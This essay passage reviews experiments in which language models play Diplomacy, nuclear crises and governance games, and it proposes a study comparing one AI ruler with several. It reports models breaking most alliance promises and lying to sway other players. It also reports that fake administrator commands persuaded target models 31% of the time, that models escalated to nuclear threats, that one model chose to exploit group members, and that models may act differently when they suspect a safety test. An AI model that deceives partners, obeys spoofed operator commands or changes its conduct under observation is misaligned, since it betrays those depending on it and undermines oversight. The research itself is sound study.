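AI models often broke their promises in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and then all move at once. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested various models as France, in 20 games each against six copies of a small model. It checked the promises of four models in eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share, 35%, and Kimi-K2 the largest, 51%. The four models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to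 join an attack or support another player's forces.

Some of these failures were probably mistakes. The count included promises that a model failed to act on, and the models often got the rules for supporting another player wrong. But an invalid order leaves an ally without support, just as a change of mind would. If regional AIs behaved like this, they might keep non-aggression pacts fairly well but be unable to defend each other against a conqueror.

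*Diplomacy* also offers some evidence on whether models turn against a leader. In nearly every case, a model's relations with the other powers got worse as it gained territory, as Waltz would expect. But this measures only how friendly the players considered each other. A coalition also needs its members to send forces, and the models broke most of their promises to send them.

Coalitions of models may also be easy to break up. Duffy and colleagues set up a position where all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to change their minds. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had little effect. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and fake administrator commands saying the other model had to obey succeeded 31% of the time.

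The king of Chu abandoned his ally for a promise of land. An AI ruler might do the same because of a message that pretends to come from its operator, a trick that couldn't have worked on a human king. All the targets were copies of one small model, and better models may resist such tricks. But if several regions ran copies of the same model, a message that worked on one member of their coalition might work on all of them.

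### Copies of one model as rivals

In *AI Arms and Influence*, each model also played one game against itself. Claude's game ended in a knockout after seven turns, and Gemini's lasted nine. GPT-5.2's game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear warnings and displays. So copies of one model do not automatically make peace when each leads its own state.

The differences between these games could come from the scenarios. Claude played itself in a crisis over a rising power, while GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute about an alliance. Two other pairings also played the alliance scenario. Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear war in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated less in a 19-turn game. GPT-5.2 against itself was the calmest of the three, but one game per pairing is very little evidence.

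*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) likewise uses one model to run all six of its rival nations. Such experiments cannot separate the effect of having similar rivals from the effect of that model's own character. To do that, researchers would need to run the same scenario many times, sometimes with one model playing every nation and sometimes with a mix of models.

The character of the model can matter a great deal. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave Sol, a larger GPT-6 model, the same decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Both were almost always willing to lead a group, but Sol started to exploit members in 42% of cases and Luna in 32%. When only Sol chose to exploit, it mostly explained that new members would soon replace those who left, whereas Luna cited the risk of losing members. The 10-point gap between the models is about as large as the one between central and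 divided starts, though the two gaps measure different things.

### How much the games can tell us

Small changes to the instructions can make a model much more aggressive. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their *Diplomacy* instructions to say that holding still never wins and that the model's units were conquistadors. Mistral-Small then kept units in place in 24% of its orders, down from 59%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, went from winning three games in ten as France to winning nine in ten. A similar effect may explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently under a deadline in Payne's crises. The results therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and a regional AI would presumably be told to govern rather than to win.

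Models may also respond to signs that they are playing a game. A prompt telling a model that it is President Alpha, facing Premier Beta, is good evidence that nobody will die. This might make the model more reckless than it would be with real weapons, or more restrained if the game looks like a safety test. Their training data includes a lot of writing about Cold War strategy, so models may partly be imitating what leaders do in books.

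The simulated states are also very simplified. In most of these games, conquered people cannot resist and the fighting ends when somebody wins, so the games leave out the conflict that critics of a global AI ruler expect after unification.

### An experiment that would compare the two

None of these experiments compares violence under one AI ruler with violence under several. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) varied the number of models playing *Diplomacy* from two to five, but it scored their skill. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) put models in charge of institutions inside one state, such as the treasury and parliament, and scored their integrity under communist, socialist and federal systems.

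A direct comparison would use one simulated world, with the same people and resources in every run, and change only who rules it. In some runs a single AI would have final authority over four regions, and in others each region would have its own AI. Other agents or human volunteers would play the subjects, who could obey, protest, revolt or try to secede. The rulers would be instructed to govern well. There would be no winner, and the rulers would not know of any final turn.

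An experiment would have to vary the number of rulers and their aims separately. Four copies of one model could each serve the whole world in some runs and only their own region in others, and four different models could do the same. If the copies serving the whole world rarely fought, peace would depend more on shared aims than on having a single ruler.

The researchers would count deaths from wars, revolts and massacres together, and record coercion separately. Some runs would begin with one ruler already in place. Others would begin with four rulers free to conquer each other or merge, and would continue long after any unification. The researchers could then estimate the harm done in getting to one ruler separately from the harm that follows.

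This would take many more runs than most of these studies had. If a major war or revolt broke out in half of the runs with four rulers and 30% of the runs with one, researchers would need about 93 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Andrews and colleagues paid between $31 and $229 for each game with one model playing. If every ruler cost that much, the comparison would cost roughly $14,000 to $106,000, before paying for the subjects. Testing each further combination of models and aims would cost more.
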